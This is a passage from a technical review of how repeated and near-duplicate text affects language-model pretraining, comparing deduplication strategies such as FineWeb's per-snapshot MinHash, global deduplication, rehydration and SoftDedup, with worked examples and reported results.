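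Their full formula fitted the results better and made each extra epoch more harmful than the last. To test it, they fixed the unique text at 500 million tokens and the total computation at the same level for every model. They then used three formulas to choose how large a model to train and for how long:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
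| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The advice to train a larger model for fewer epochs contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the difference to constants that Muennighoff's team took from another group's experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the team's own single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explained 99%.

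The penalty also depends on weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, but it also increased loss when the model saw each text only once. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models with at most a billion parameters, trained for at most 16 epochs, so its constants may not hold for the largest models.

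### The most harmful number of copies

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so their small models received far more text per parameter than their large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with training lengths that depended on model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated corpus of educational web pages. The standard length was 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla law recommends, and for most sizes they also tried lengths from a quarter of that to four times as long.

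In each run with repetition, 10% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared R times, and the rest came from documents that appeared once. For a model trained on T tokens, the repeated documents therefore contained 0.1T/R tokens before copying, so a higher R meant more copies of fewer documents. The researchers mixed the copies randomly into the training text and measured loss on about 150 million tokens that they had held back before choosing which documents to repeat.

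Loss again peaked at an intermediate number of copies, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. The smallest model did worst when it saw about 50,000 tokens 1,400 times, and the largest when it saw about 4.5 million tokens 155 times. Training length had little effect on where the peak occurred.

To express the damage as wasted computation, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the six standard-length runs without repetition:

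L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They then found the point on the curve that matched the loss of each run with repetition. For the largest model, the curve gives a loss of 2.93 at full computation. With the worst repeat count, the loss was about 3.01, which the curve reaches with only 67% of the computation. A rise in loss of less than 3% was therefore equivalent to wasting a third of the computation, because loss falls very slowly as computation increases.

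At the standard training length, the most harmful number of repeats wasted 19% of the computation for the smallest model, 26% for the 153-million-parameter model and 33% for the largest. The repeated tokens made up only a tenth of the training text, so the waste would have been about 10% if the models had learned nothing from them. The repeated text must therefore have interfered with what the models learned from the rest.

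These percentages are rough because the curve has three constants fitted to only six runs, and each setting was tried once. The finding that damage peaks at intermediate repeat counts is better supported, because it appeared in both studies and across many settings.

Chudnovsky and colleagues also fitted a formula for the most harmful repeat count:

R_peak = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

The formula gives about eight copies for a model with 7 billion parameters. For models with more than about 60 billion parameters, it gives less than one copy, which is impossible, so it can't hold at the largest scales. Even the figure for 7 billion parameters is a guess, because a model that size is 20 times as large as the largest one tested.

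Wang and colleagues at Tencent found that real corpora can contain a similar amount of repetition. But they counted repeated lines rather than whole documents, and if a model trains on only a small part of a corpus, its training data will include few of the copies.

### Why the damage peaks in the middle

Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in linear regression, a much simpler model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Their model isn't given some of the features that affect the answer. The effect of the missing features looks like random noise, which normally averages out over many examples, but copies of an example all have the same noise, so it adds up instead.

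A model with a single weight shows how large this effect can be. Suppose it learns from 1,000 examples, whose noise is independent with variance 1, and whose visible feature is always 1 or −1. The error in the estimated weight then has a variance of 1/1,000. If 100 of the examples are copies of one example, their noise is identical, and the variance becomes

(900 + 100²)/1,000² = 0.0109

This is the variance expected from only 92 independent examples. With ten examples repeated ten times each, the variance is (900 + 10 × 10²)/1,000² = 0.0019, equivalent to 526 independent examples. Concentrating the same amount of repetition on fewer examples therefore does more damage in this case.

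A model with many weights can limit the damage from a very small pool of repeated examples. One heavily repeated example affects only one combination of the weights, and the model can still learn the others from the remaining data. The harm peaks when the pool has enough examples to affect many combinations and enough copies of each to add a lot of noise. A larger model has more combinations to distort, so the most harmful pool is also larger, as in the language models. The peak therefore doesn't require anything specific to language models, but they may still fail for a different reason.

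### When differently worded texts act as copies

The experiments described so far repeated identical text. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* argues that translations and paraphrases also act increasingly like copies as models become more capable, because capable models learn similar things from texts with the same meaning. It also argues that large corpora contain more such texts than small samples suggest.

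The evidence for the first part comes from gradients. A document's gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss on the document. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters. If two documents have gradients that point in the same direction, they change the model in the same way, so the second adds little new.

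The researchers made altered versions of 1,000 educational web pages by translating them into Chinese, French and German, deleting 5% of the words, replacing 5% of the characters, or capitalising every other letter. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each page and its altered versions, and compared it with the similarity between unrelated English pages.

In weaker models, a page's gradient was often no more similar to its translation's gradient than to an unrelated English page's, so the language of the text mattered more than its meaning. In more capable models, the gradients of a page and its translation were clearly more similar than those of unrelated pages. This similarity increased during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps. This is good evidence that stronger models treat translations as related, but it doesn't show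 that a translation is as redundant as an exact copy, whose gradient is identical to the original's in any model.

For the second part, the researchers embedded about 190 million web documents that had already been deduplicated. They drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found the nearest neighbour of each document within its sample. Neighbours naturally get closer as a sample grows. If documents were spread evenly in d dimensions, the average gap, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity, would be proportional to

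N^(−2/d)

where N is here the number of documents in the sample. With 128 dimensions, ten times as many documents would reduce the gap by only about 3.5%. The measured gap followed a power law in samples of up to about a million documents, but it shrank much faster in samples of more than 10 million. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, the departure began at about a tenth of that size, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied.

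Sampling may explain much of this pattern. If a document has exactly one close match among the 190 million, that match has a 0.5% chance of being in a sample of a million documents and a 53% chance of being in a sample of 100 million. Small samples would therefore miss many matches that large ones include. Developers should be cautious about estimating semantic duplication from a small sample, but the result doesn't show how quickly new crawls would add semantic duplicates.

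### The effective number of documents

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* combines the two parts in a formula for the number of independent documents that would provide as much information as n partly redundant ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff)

K_eff is the effective number of different meanings in the documents' source. ρ is the average similarity between the gradients of two differently worded documents with the same meaning, after subtracting what all gradients have in common. It ranges from 0, if the model treats the two documents as unrelated, to 1, if it treats them as copies.

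The formula follows from averaging the gradients of n randomly chosen documents:

1. If all the gradients are independent and have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n.
2. Any two documents have the same meaning with probability 1/K_eff. If they do, their gradients have covariance ρσ².
3. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different documents, so these covariances raise the variance of the average to (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff).
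4. An average of n_eff independent gradients has variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

Suppose a source contains 50 million equally common meanings. For a weak model with ρ = 0.1 and a capable one with ρ = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Documents in training | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 million | 8.6 million |
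| 100 million | 83 million | 38 million |
| 1 billion | 333 million | 59 million |
| Upper limit | 500 million | 62.5 million |

With 10 million documents, the two models benefit almost equally. With a billion, the capable model's effective number of documents is less than a fifth of the weak model's. The effective number cannot exceed K_eff/ρ, so beyond a certain point more documents from the same source add almost nothing. These values of ρ are only illustrative.

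If some meanings are more common than others, K_eff is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. A template that supplies 10% of all documents adds 0.1², or 0.01, to this sum, so K_eff can't exceed 100 however varied the other documents are. This makes the formula unreliable when repetition is very uneven. It would predict the most harm when one document supplies all the repeated text, but Chudnovsky and colleagues found that harm decreased again when the repeated pool became very small.

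### Training on limited pools

The researchers also trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on random draws from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. They put each document back after drawing it, so small pools produced many repeats. For comparison, they trained similar models on text with almost no repeats.

The smallest models had nearly normal losses even with small pools of distinct text, but the penalty grew rapidly with model size. Developers often use a series of small models to predict how a large one will perform, so they could miss a shortage of distinct text that affects only the large model.

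The researchers also gave larger models more text, following the Chinchilla law, so the largest model's run drew about ten times as many documents from each pool as the smallest's and repeated each one about ten times as often. The growing penalty therefore reflects this extra repetition as well as any greater sensitivity larger models have to it.

They described the relative increase in loss with the formula

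Δ = a C^β K^(−γ)

where C is the amount of computation, K is the number of documents in the pool, and the other letters are fitted constants. With these constants, the predicted losses differed from the measured ones by 0.77% on average.

In a real corpus, nobody knows the number of distinct meanings, so the researchers also estimated it from embeddings. They embed a sample of documents and calculate the average similarity of each document to its nearest neighbour. Suppose that the average in a sample of a million is 0.84, that it would be 0.80 without any duplicates, and that duplicates have a similarity of 1. The share of documents with a duplicate in the sample is then

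q = (0.84 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.2

and the effective number of meanings is

K_eff = (1,000,000 − 1)/(−ln(1 − 0.2)) ≈ 4.5 million

Using such estimates instead of the true pool sizes raised the average error only slightly, to 0.90%. The method would be harder to apply to paraphrases, because their typical similarity is below 1 and depends on the embedding model. If that similarity were 0.9 in this example, q would be 0.4 and the estimate would fall to about 2 million.

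The main limitation is that every repeat in these training runs was an exact copy. The researchers couldn't train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so they used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. Exact copies have identical gradients in every model, so ρ is already 1 for the smallest model. The runs therefore can't test the central claim that the same paraphrases and translations become more redundant as a model grows. A direct test would require training large models on the same corpus with and without its semantic duplicates.

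## Deduplicating within each crawl or across all of them

Common Crawl crawls the same pages repeatedly, so developers who combine snapshots have to decide how widely to search for copies. Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves 50 copies of a page captured in 50 snapshots, while deduplicating globally, across every snapshot and source, leaves one.

Deduplicating across all crawls instead of within each one can make a corpus several times smaller. *Olmo 3* describes two rounds of hashing on documents from 104 snapshots. The first round, within each snapshot, removed 24% of the documents. The second, across all snapshots, removed more than half of the remainder, bringing the total removed to 66%. Copies within a snapshot are still common. In *RefinedGAW*, 31% of the texts in a given snapshot were captured more than once in that snapshot.

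Some early pipelines deduplicated within each crawl, and others across all of them. *CCNet* (2019) processed each snapshot independently and found that repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text even within a single snapshot. *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of web pages paired with their translations, kept one version of each URL across 68 snapshots, which reduced 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion.

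### Reasons to expect a benefit from removing more

Deduplicating across all crawls seemed the natural next step because copies waste computation and encourage memorisation. The RefinedWeb experiments also seemed to support it. Penedo and colleagues applied their deduplication method to four existing datasets, trained billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens from each version, and averaged accuracy over six tasks.

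| Dataset | Text removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| OSCAR-21.09 | 10.8% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| The Pile | 45.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OSCAR-22.01 | 60.8% | 52.7% | 55.6% |

Every dataset improved, and those that lost the most text improved the most. But those datasets also started with the most duplicates. OSCAR-22.01, a web corpus, had not been deduplicated before. The results show that deduplication helps a repetitive corpus, but not that each further round helps.

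Penedo and colleagues deduplicated RefinedWeb only partly across crawls. They lacked the computing power to process all the data together, so they split it into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every snapshot, and searched each part separately for duplicates. They also kept a list of the URLs they had retained and removed pages with those URLs from later parts. This usually left one copy of a page captured many times at the same URL, but it missed copies at different URLs in different parts.

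SlimPajama's developers went further and compared documents across sources as well. They dropped very short documents from RedPajama and ran MinHash on all seven of its sources together, which reduced 1.2 trillion tokens to 627 billion, according to Shen and colleagues. Duplicates made up 63.8% of the bytes from Common Crawl and 46.2% of those from GitHub, but only 6.9% of C4 and less than 2.5% of each other source. RedPajama's developers had prepared the Common Crawl part with CCNet's software, which treats snapshots separately, so recrawled pages probably account for much of the 63.8%.

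Shen and colleagues argue that global deduplication is generally preferable. Their best model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 330 billion training tokens, averaged 40.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 38.0 for a similar model trained on RedPajama. But the two models' training data also differed in the proportions of each source. A model trained on another mixture of the same deduplicated text averaged 37.6, so the proportions alone could explain the gain.

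### FineWeb's test of global deduplication

When building FineWeb in 2024, Penedo and colleagues also assumed at first that more deduplication is better. Their 96 snapshots contained about 36 trillion tokens after text extraction and basic filtering. They ran MinHash on the newest snapshot first and worked back to the oldest, removing any document that matched another in the same snapshot or in a newer one. The oldest snapshots lost 90% or more of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained overall.

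The team then trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on each version of the data, using different random seeds and different random samples of 350 billion tokens. They averaged each pair's scores on eight benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and reasoning. Global deduplication improved scores only slightly over no deduplication and left them well below those of a model trained on RefinedWeb. The paper reports the scores only as learning curves, which show gaps of at most a few percentage points.

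To find out what had gone wrong, the team looked at one of the oldest snapshots, 2013-48 (the 48th week of 2013). They compared two sets of text from it:

- **Kept:** the 31 billion tokens that had survived global deduplication.
- **Removed:** the roughly 460 billion tokens that global deduplication had deleted, which the team then deduplicated on their own, leaving 171 billion.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer account by the same team, adds that each model in this comparison trained on 28 billion tokens. The model trained on the removed text scored clearly higher throughout training than the one trained on the kept text. When the team read samples, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the kept text. The paper describes the kept text as 10% of the original snapshot, although its token counts imply about 6%.

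### Why the surviving text was worse

A useful page often stays online for years and reappears in later snapshots, while a spam page may disappear within weeks. Randomly generated keyword lists are also unlikely to share enough wording with any other page for MinHash to match them. Global deduplication therefore removes many copies of useful pages but few of spam.

Suppose each of 96 snapshots contains 900 useful pages and 100 spam pages. Each useful page stays online for ten snapshots, so new ones replace 90 of them between one snapshot and the next. Each spam page appears in only one snapshot. Deduplicating each snapshot separately removes no pages, so 10% of the corpus is spam.

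If the developer instead works from newest to oldest, the newest snapshot keeps all its pages. Every older snapshot keeps its 100 spam pages but only the 90 useful pages that disappeared before the next crawl. The corpus ends up with 9,450 useful pages and 9,600 spam pages, so about half of it is spam. Global deduplication raises the share of spam by removing repeated copies of useful pages.

Measurements on FineWeb fit this explanation. In two old snapshots, the share of characters in lines that repeat within the same document was higher after global deduplication than after separate deduplication, at 0.01 versus 0.0058 in 2013-48 and 0.011 versus 0.0053 in 2015-22. Documents in which few lines end with punctuation were also more common after global deduplication, and many of these contained only short lists or page-layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up".

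The direct comparison of kept and removed text covers only one snapshot, and snapshots differ. The FineWeb team later trained two models on each of the 96 snapshots, using 27 billion tokens per model, and reported that some snapshots gave far worse results than others, for reasons it couldn't identify. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a second version of the RedPajama dataset, whose developers also deduplicated from newest to oldest. They found a sudden drop in unique documents for crawls between 2014 and 2017, which they attribute to a different list of starting addresses for the crawler. How much of an old snapshot survives deduplication therefore depends partly on which pages the crawler visited.

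### Deduplicating each snapshot separately

The FineWeb team next ran MinHash on each snapshot separately, with the same settings. This left 20 trillion tokens, five times as many as global deduplication had left, and a model trained on a sample of them matched the one trained on RefinedWeb.

The team suggests that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters that occur in every snapshot and contain hundreds of thousands of documents. Deduplicating each snapshot separately reduces such a cluster to at most 96 copies, one per snapshot. They think removing copies from clusters with fewer than about 100 documents can do harm, because many of these documents are ordinary pages that the crawler revisited.

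They also tried to improve the 20 trillion tokens with four simpler forms of global deduplication:

| Method | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one document per URL | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each line of at least 10 words, then drop documents with fewer than 3 sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

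All four methods gave worse results than separate deduplication alone. The paper calls them "lighter", but they removed about as much text as global MinHash, which would have cut the 20 trillion tokens by 80%. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of moderate deduplication between snapshots. The three line-based methods also cut text out of documents, which can itself do damage.

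Hugging Face notes that combining a few snapshots might still help. For a model for Indian languages, *Krutrim LLM* (2024) divided 93 snapshots into batches spanning one to two years and ran MinHash within each batch, because searching across all of them seemed likely to remove too much data.

### Processing order and the choice of survivor

FineWeb's worst text ended up in its oldest snapshots because deduplication ran from newest to oldest. In the example above, reversing the order would leave the oldest snapshot intact and the newer ones mostly spam. Keeping a random copy of each duplicated page would spread the useful pages more evenly. But with either method, the whole corpus would still contain 9,450 useful pages and 9,600 spam pages, so a random sample used for training would have the same mixture.

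The order in which snapshots are deduplicated matters more when developers use them separately or draw equal amounts from each. Okazaki and colleagues always kept the newest copy of a duplicated page in their Japanese corpus, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. Anyone who trained a model on only those surviving pages would get an unusual selection of that year's web.

A rule for choosing which duplicate to keep can leave a better copy in the corpus. *CCAligned*, for example, kept the longest version of each page. But such a rule doesn't affect pages that have only one copy, so it can't remove spam that appears only once.

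### How much depends on filtering

Better filters could remove the spam directly. If a filter in the example deleted 90% of the spam pages and no useful ones, spam would fall from half of the globally deduplicated corpus to 9%. With separate deduplication it would make up 1%, so global deduplication would still be worse, but by much less. Hugging Face also suggests that the effect may become less important as filters improve.

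RefinedWeb supports this view. It removed revisited URLs across all snapshots, yet models trained on it performed as well as those trained on FineWeb, which deduplicated each snapshot separately. RefinedWeb's filters also deleted menu items, social-media counters and similar lines, and dropped a document if such lines exceeded 5% of it, a step that FineWeb's basic filters left out. The pipelines differed in other ways too, so filtering may not be the whole explanation, but RefinedWeb shows that removing duplicates across snapshots doesn't always lower scores.

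The FineWeb team later used the differences between the two versions of old snapshots to design new filters, such as one that drops documents in which 12% or fewer of the lines end with punctuation. They had already chosen to deduplicate each crawl separately, so their published comparison tests global deduplication only with the earlier, weaker filters.

### What a 350-billion-token test can measure

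FineWeb's test was also unlikely to detect the harm from repeated pages. To show why, the team simulated 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each, so every document had 100 copies in the full collection. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once. In a sample of 350 billion, each document would appear 1.75 times on average.

Real snapshots overlap much less. Global deduplication left a fifth as much text as separate deduplication, or about one copy of a page for every five. If a page has five copies in the 20 trillion tokens, a sample of 350 billion contains an average of 0.09 of those copies, so the model rarely trains on the page twice. The test therefore measured the benefit of a better mixture of pages but almost none of the harm from repetition.

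A training run over all 20 trillion tokens would include that page five times, and would include a page 96 times if it appeared in all 96 snapshots. Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over a whole corpus did little harm, but in the experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, repeating a small part of the data about 100 times did the most damage to one model. FineWeb's result is therefore better evidence for short training runs than for long ones.

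### Global deduplication with controlled repetition

A developer can also deduplicate globally and then decide how often the model sees each kind of document. *K2-V2* took this approach with 99 snapshots and a set of curated sources, such as research papers and court opinions. It argues that global deduplication makes repetition deliberate rather than accidental.

The developers began with 48.83 billion documents. A Bloom filter removed exact duplicates and left 40.21 billion, a cut of about 18%. The cut was far larger in *Olmo 3*, at 66%, probably because the Bloom filter step here was "local", in the paper's term, and so missed many copies in other snapshots. Global MinHash then removed most of the duplicates, and the web part of the finished corpus has about 6.4 billion documents. The developers deliberately repeated some of these when they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about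 12 trillion tokens.

The web corpus behind the model, *TxT360*, provides some independent support for FineWeb's finding. Its developers say that the raw distribution after global deduplication is "suboptimal" and that the documents need new weights. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, on FineWeb and on versions of their own corpus. Evaluation tables uploaded by hunterhector include these scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short text, after 130,000 training steps:

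| Training data | No examples in the prompt | Ten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 75.7% | 71.8% |
| TxT360, base version | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| TxT360, first set of repeated documents | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| TxT360, second set of repeated documents | 72.6% | 71.0% |

The base version did worst, and repeating selected documents closed part of the gap with FineWeb. The comparison between TxT360 versions is more informative, because FineWeb also differs in its filters and sources. HellaSwag may also favour FineWeb, whose developers used that benchmark to choose their processing steps.

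Differences in filtering can have an even larger effect. In reply to hankcs in *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, the TxT360 team reported that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 800 billion tokens, scored about 36 on MMLU with DCLM's text but close to chance with TxT360's. DCLM keeps many duplicates but selects documents much more strictly, which probably explains most of the gap.

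Datakit, the data pipeline of the open Marin project, combines global deduplication with weights learned from experiments. Held reports that in September 2026 Datakit removed 2.33 billion of the 18.71 billion documents in the pool, or 12%. The removed documents were shorter than average, since they held only 8% of the tokens (2.13 of 25.25 trillion). The share removed is small compared with that in *K2-V2*, presumably because other teams had already deduplicated many of the input datasets.

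Datakit then sorts the remaining documents into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five levels of quality. The Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from each group's weight in the mixture. If global deduplication leaves too much poor text, the team can give the low-quality groups less weight. This addresses the problem that FineWeb found, if the quality scores are accurate and the best mixture for small models also suits large ones.

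Neither *K2-V2* nor Held reports a matching model trained on separately deduplicated snapshots, so their work shows that global deduplication is practical at this scale, but not that it produces better models. The evidence favours separate deduplication for developers who sample uniformly from lightly filtered text, and is weaker for those who filter strictly or set their own sampling weights.

Global deduplication is also easier to reverse if developers record what they removed. For each web document with duplicates, *TxT360* gives the number of copies and the number of snapshots they came from, although the second figure is incomplete for some documents processed early. One page about LG televisions had 166 copies in 57 snapshots. Developers could train on it 57 times to roughly reproduce the effect of deduplicating each snapshot separately, once to keep the effect of global deduplication,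 or any number of times in between.

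## Quality filters and the number of copies to keep

In FineWeb's tests, global deduplication raised the share of low-quality pages, though better filters might have removed them. The order of filtering and deduplication also affects which pages survive, and the number of copies a page had can help a developer judge its quality.

### Which step to run first

Most pipelines begin with simple filters because these leave fewer documents to compare. *Olmo 3* reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion with rule-based filters before looking for duplicates. Deduplicating first would have meant hashing 6.5 times as many documents.

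Filters that run a neural network on every document are instead better run after deduplication, because scoring copies wastes computation. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* estimates that scoring 300 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per second takes about 8,000 GPU-hours. MinHash reduced the paper's Arabic collection from 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion, so deduplicating first would save about 3,400 of those hours. *K2-V2* describes a compromise in which simple rules were applied first, followed by deduplication, and then a small language model and a formatting score were used to select a high-quality subset called BestOfWeb, with about 22% of the documents.

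Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb2 before any quality filtering, although this took more computation. They wanted to test filters on text that no later step would change. To adapt FineWeb's filters to other languages, they compared several ways of setting the thresholds and trained 207 models, each on 29 billion tokens. Deduplicating afterwards could have made these results misleading. For example, a filter that removes a template with 100,000 copies would look like a large improvement when tested on the crawl before deduplication, even though deduplication would have reduced the template to one copy.

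### How a good page can disappear

Running a quality filter before or after deduplication doesn't affect which exact duplicates survive, because a filter that depends only on the text accepts either all identical copies or none. The order can matter for near-duplicates, because the filter can accept one and reject another.

Suppose Common Crawl captured the same 400-word article in 2019 and 2024. In 2019, the extraction program returned a clean copy with ten paragraphs, each ending in a full stop. In 2024, after a site redesign, it also returned 80 one-word menu items below the article, each on its own line. The two versions share 396 of 476 five-word shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.83, and FineWeb's banding matches them 97% of the time.

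If the pipeline deduplicates first and keeps the newest copy, the 2024 version of the article survives. Only 10 of its 90 lines (11%) end with punctuation, and FineWeb's punctuation filter drops documents at 12% or below, so the filter then removes it. The article is missing from the corpus, although the 2019 copy would have passed. *CCAligned* keeps the longest copy, which would have the same result here, and a random choice would lose the article half the time. If the pipeline filters first, it drops the 2024 version and keeps the clean 2019 copy.

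Filtering before deduplicating loses fewer good pages, and the difference grows with the number of captures of each page. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects each capture of a good page with probability f, independently of the others. Deduplicating first and keeping a random copy loses the page with probability f. Filtering first loses it only if the filter rejects all c captures, which has probability f^c. With f = 20% and five captures, the probability of losing the page is 20% if deduplication comes first and 0.03% if filtering does.

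The same arithmetic helps spam survive. If a filter misses 10% of spam captures, a spam page with ten captures has a 10% chance of surviving when deduplication comes first and a 65% chance when filtering comes first. Captures of the same page usually resemble each other, so the real differences are smaller in both cases.

A pipeline can avoid the trade-off by choosing which copy to keep based on quality, as the ranking in *Beam Model Technical Report* does. *Olmo 3* first filters documents with its rules, then keeps the newest copy among those that pass. Any later quality score is computed on that copy, even if an older one was cleaner.

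### What the number of copies indicates

People repost useful pages, and useful pages often stay online through many crawls. *K2-V2* therefore recommends the number of years a document persists as a simple signal of quality. But spammers also copy their pages, and companies reuse legal notices. A document with 60 copies could be a repair guide that one site kept online through 60 crawls or a disclaimer that 60 sites published.

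The training mixture in *K2-V2* gives some evidence about how copy counts relate to quality. The developers list how much web text came from documents with different numbers of duplicates, separately for BestOfWeb and for the remaining web text. Dividing one by the other gives these ratios:

| Duplicates found | BestOfWeb tokens for each token of other web text |
|---|---|
| 1 (no other copy) | 0.40 |
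| 2–5 | 1.01 |
| 6–10 | 1.69 |
| 11–100 | 1.95 |
| 101–1,000 | 2.18 |
| More than 1,000 | 1.40 |

The developers repeated documents according to their number of duplicates. If they used the same repetition settings for both sets of text, the effect of repetition cancels out within each row, and the pattern reflects the selection step. That step was more likely to select pages with copies, but this tendency was weaker for pages with more than 1,000. This fits the finding that the largest clusters consist mainly of templates. The ratios describe only one selection method, and the pages it selects might not be the ones a model learns most from.

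### Rehydration in FineWeb2

Penedo and colleagues used the relationship between copies and quality to decide how often to repeat each document after global deduplication. They call this rehydration, and it works as follows:

1. Deduplicate all the text in a language, and record the size of each surviving document's duplicate cluster.
2. Run the quality filters, and calculate what share of documents they reject overall and for each cluster size.
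3. Give a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate, so that each of its documents appears ten times.
4. Give a weight of 1 to every cluster size with a rejection rate above the overall rate.
5. Set the remaining weights by interpolating between these values.

If the interpolation is linear, the weight for cluster size c is

w(c) = 1 + 9 × (f − f_c)/(f − f_min)

where f is the overall rejection rate, f_c is the rate for clusters of size c, and f_min is the lowest rate for any size. The next table uses invented rejection rates with an overall rate of 50%. It also gives the fixed weights from *K2-V2*, which depend only on the number of duplicates.

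| Cluster size | Rejected by filters | Weight with rehydration | Weight in *K2-V2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 45% | 3.25 | 3 |
| 20 | 30% | 10 | 5 |
| 500 | 40% | 5.5 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 70% | 1 | 10 |

In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of documents without duplicates and of documents in the largest clusters. Most of the other languages checked had a similar U-shaped pattern, but the cluster sizes at which the rejection rate fell and rose depended on the size of the corpus. A page with 20 copies may be ordinary in a large corpus and among the most repeated in a small one, so fixed weights chosen for English may not suit other languages.

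Rejection rates measure the filters' decisions, not the data's effect on a trained model, so Penedo and colleagues also trained separate models on documents from different ranges of cluster size. The results closely matched the rejection rates, which supports using the rates as a substitute for training runs that requires less compute.

They tested the full pipeline by training a 1.46-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens for each of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They describe the gain from rehydration as generally strong, with little downside. Rehydration also helped the languages in which deduplication had brought little or no improvement.

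Because both versions had the same filters and training length, the comparison isolates the effect of repeating some documents more than others. It doesn't show that cluster size is the best way to choose which documents to repeat, and a direct quality score for each document might work as well. For languages with little web text, such as Swahili, both models were probably trained on the whole corpus many times, so rehydration there mainly changed each document's share of the training text.

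### Agreement between datasets

*Mix, MinHash, and Match*, from December 2025, counts how many datasets contain a text instead of how many copies exist. Its two authors combined existing web datasets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, filtered them, and grouped near-duplicates with MinHash. They then kept one copy of each text that occurred in at least two datasets. They reasoned that a page is more likely to be good if several teams with different filters have kept it. The method needs almost no extra computation, because MinHash has already found the matches.

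They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens from each version. An average score of 0 in this table is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Language | Best single dataset | All datasets, deduplicated | Texts found in at least two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

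Much of the improvement over the best single dataset, which the paper emphasises, could come from combining sources. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of agreement, which raised the score by 0.008 in Arabic, hardly changed it in Turkish and lowered it slightly in Hindi.

The researchers also repeated the comparison without texts found only in the best dataset. In Turkish, the gain from agreement grew from 0.001 to 0.012, with scores of 0.203 for the selected texts and 0.191 for the full mixture. In Arabic, it stayed at 0.008, with scores of 0.152 and 0.144. The Turkish result suggests that agreement may be more useful when a developer has no single high-quality dataset, but the Arabic result doesn't support this.

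The datasets are also less independent than the reasoning requires. Most derive from Common Crawl, and CulturaX incorporates mC4, the multilingual version of C4. When C4 and CulturaX both contain a page, CulturaX may have taken it from mC4. A page's absence from other datasets is also weak evidence that it is low quality. ArabicWeb24 was the best single Arabic dataset, yet 94% of its documents remained after deduplication against the other sources, so few of them had copies there.

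Selecting only shared texts left about a third of the deduplicated tokens. This did not hurt results in a test on 29 billion tokens, but a longer training run would have to repeat the smaller set sooner than the full deduplicated set.

### Sampling by how common the wording is

In 2024, He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, proposed keeping every document and showing the model fewer of those with common wording. They trained a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it, then used it to calculate how common a document of N tokens is:

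p = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

where P₁ to P_N are the probabilities that the model gives to the document's tokens. This is the inverse of perplexity, so a document with a perplexity of 50 has p = 0.02. They sorted the documents by p, divided them into 20 groups of equal size, and gave each group a sampling weight proportional to

(1/p)^T

where p is now the group's value and T controls how strongly the weights differ. In the main experiment, the least common group had ten times the weight of the most common one.

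He et al. trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens from the Common Crawl part of RedPajama and averaged accuracy over 12 tasks.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RedPajama, sampled at random | 36.78% |
| SlimPajama, deduplicated with MinHash | 37.38% |
| RedPajama with SoftDedup | 38.55% |

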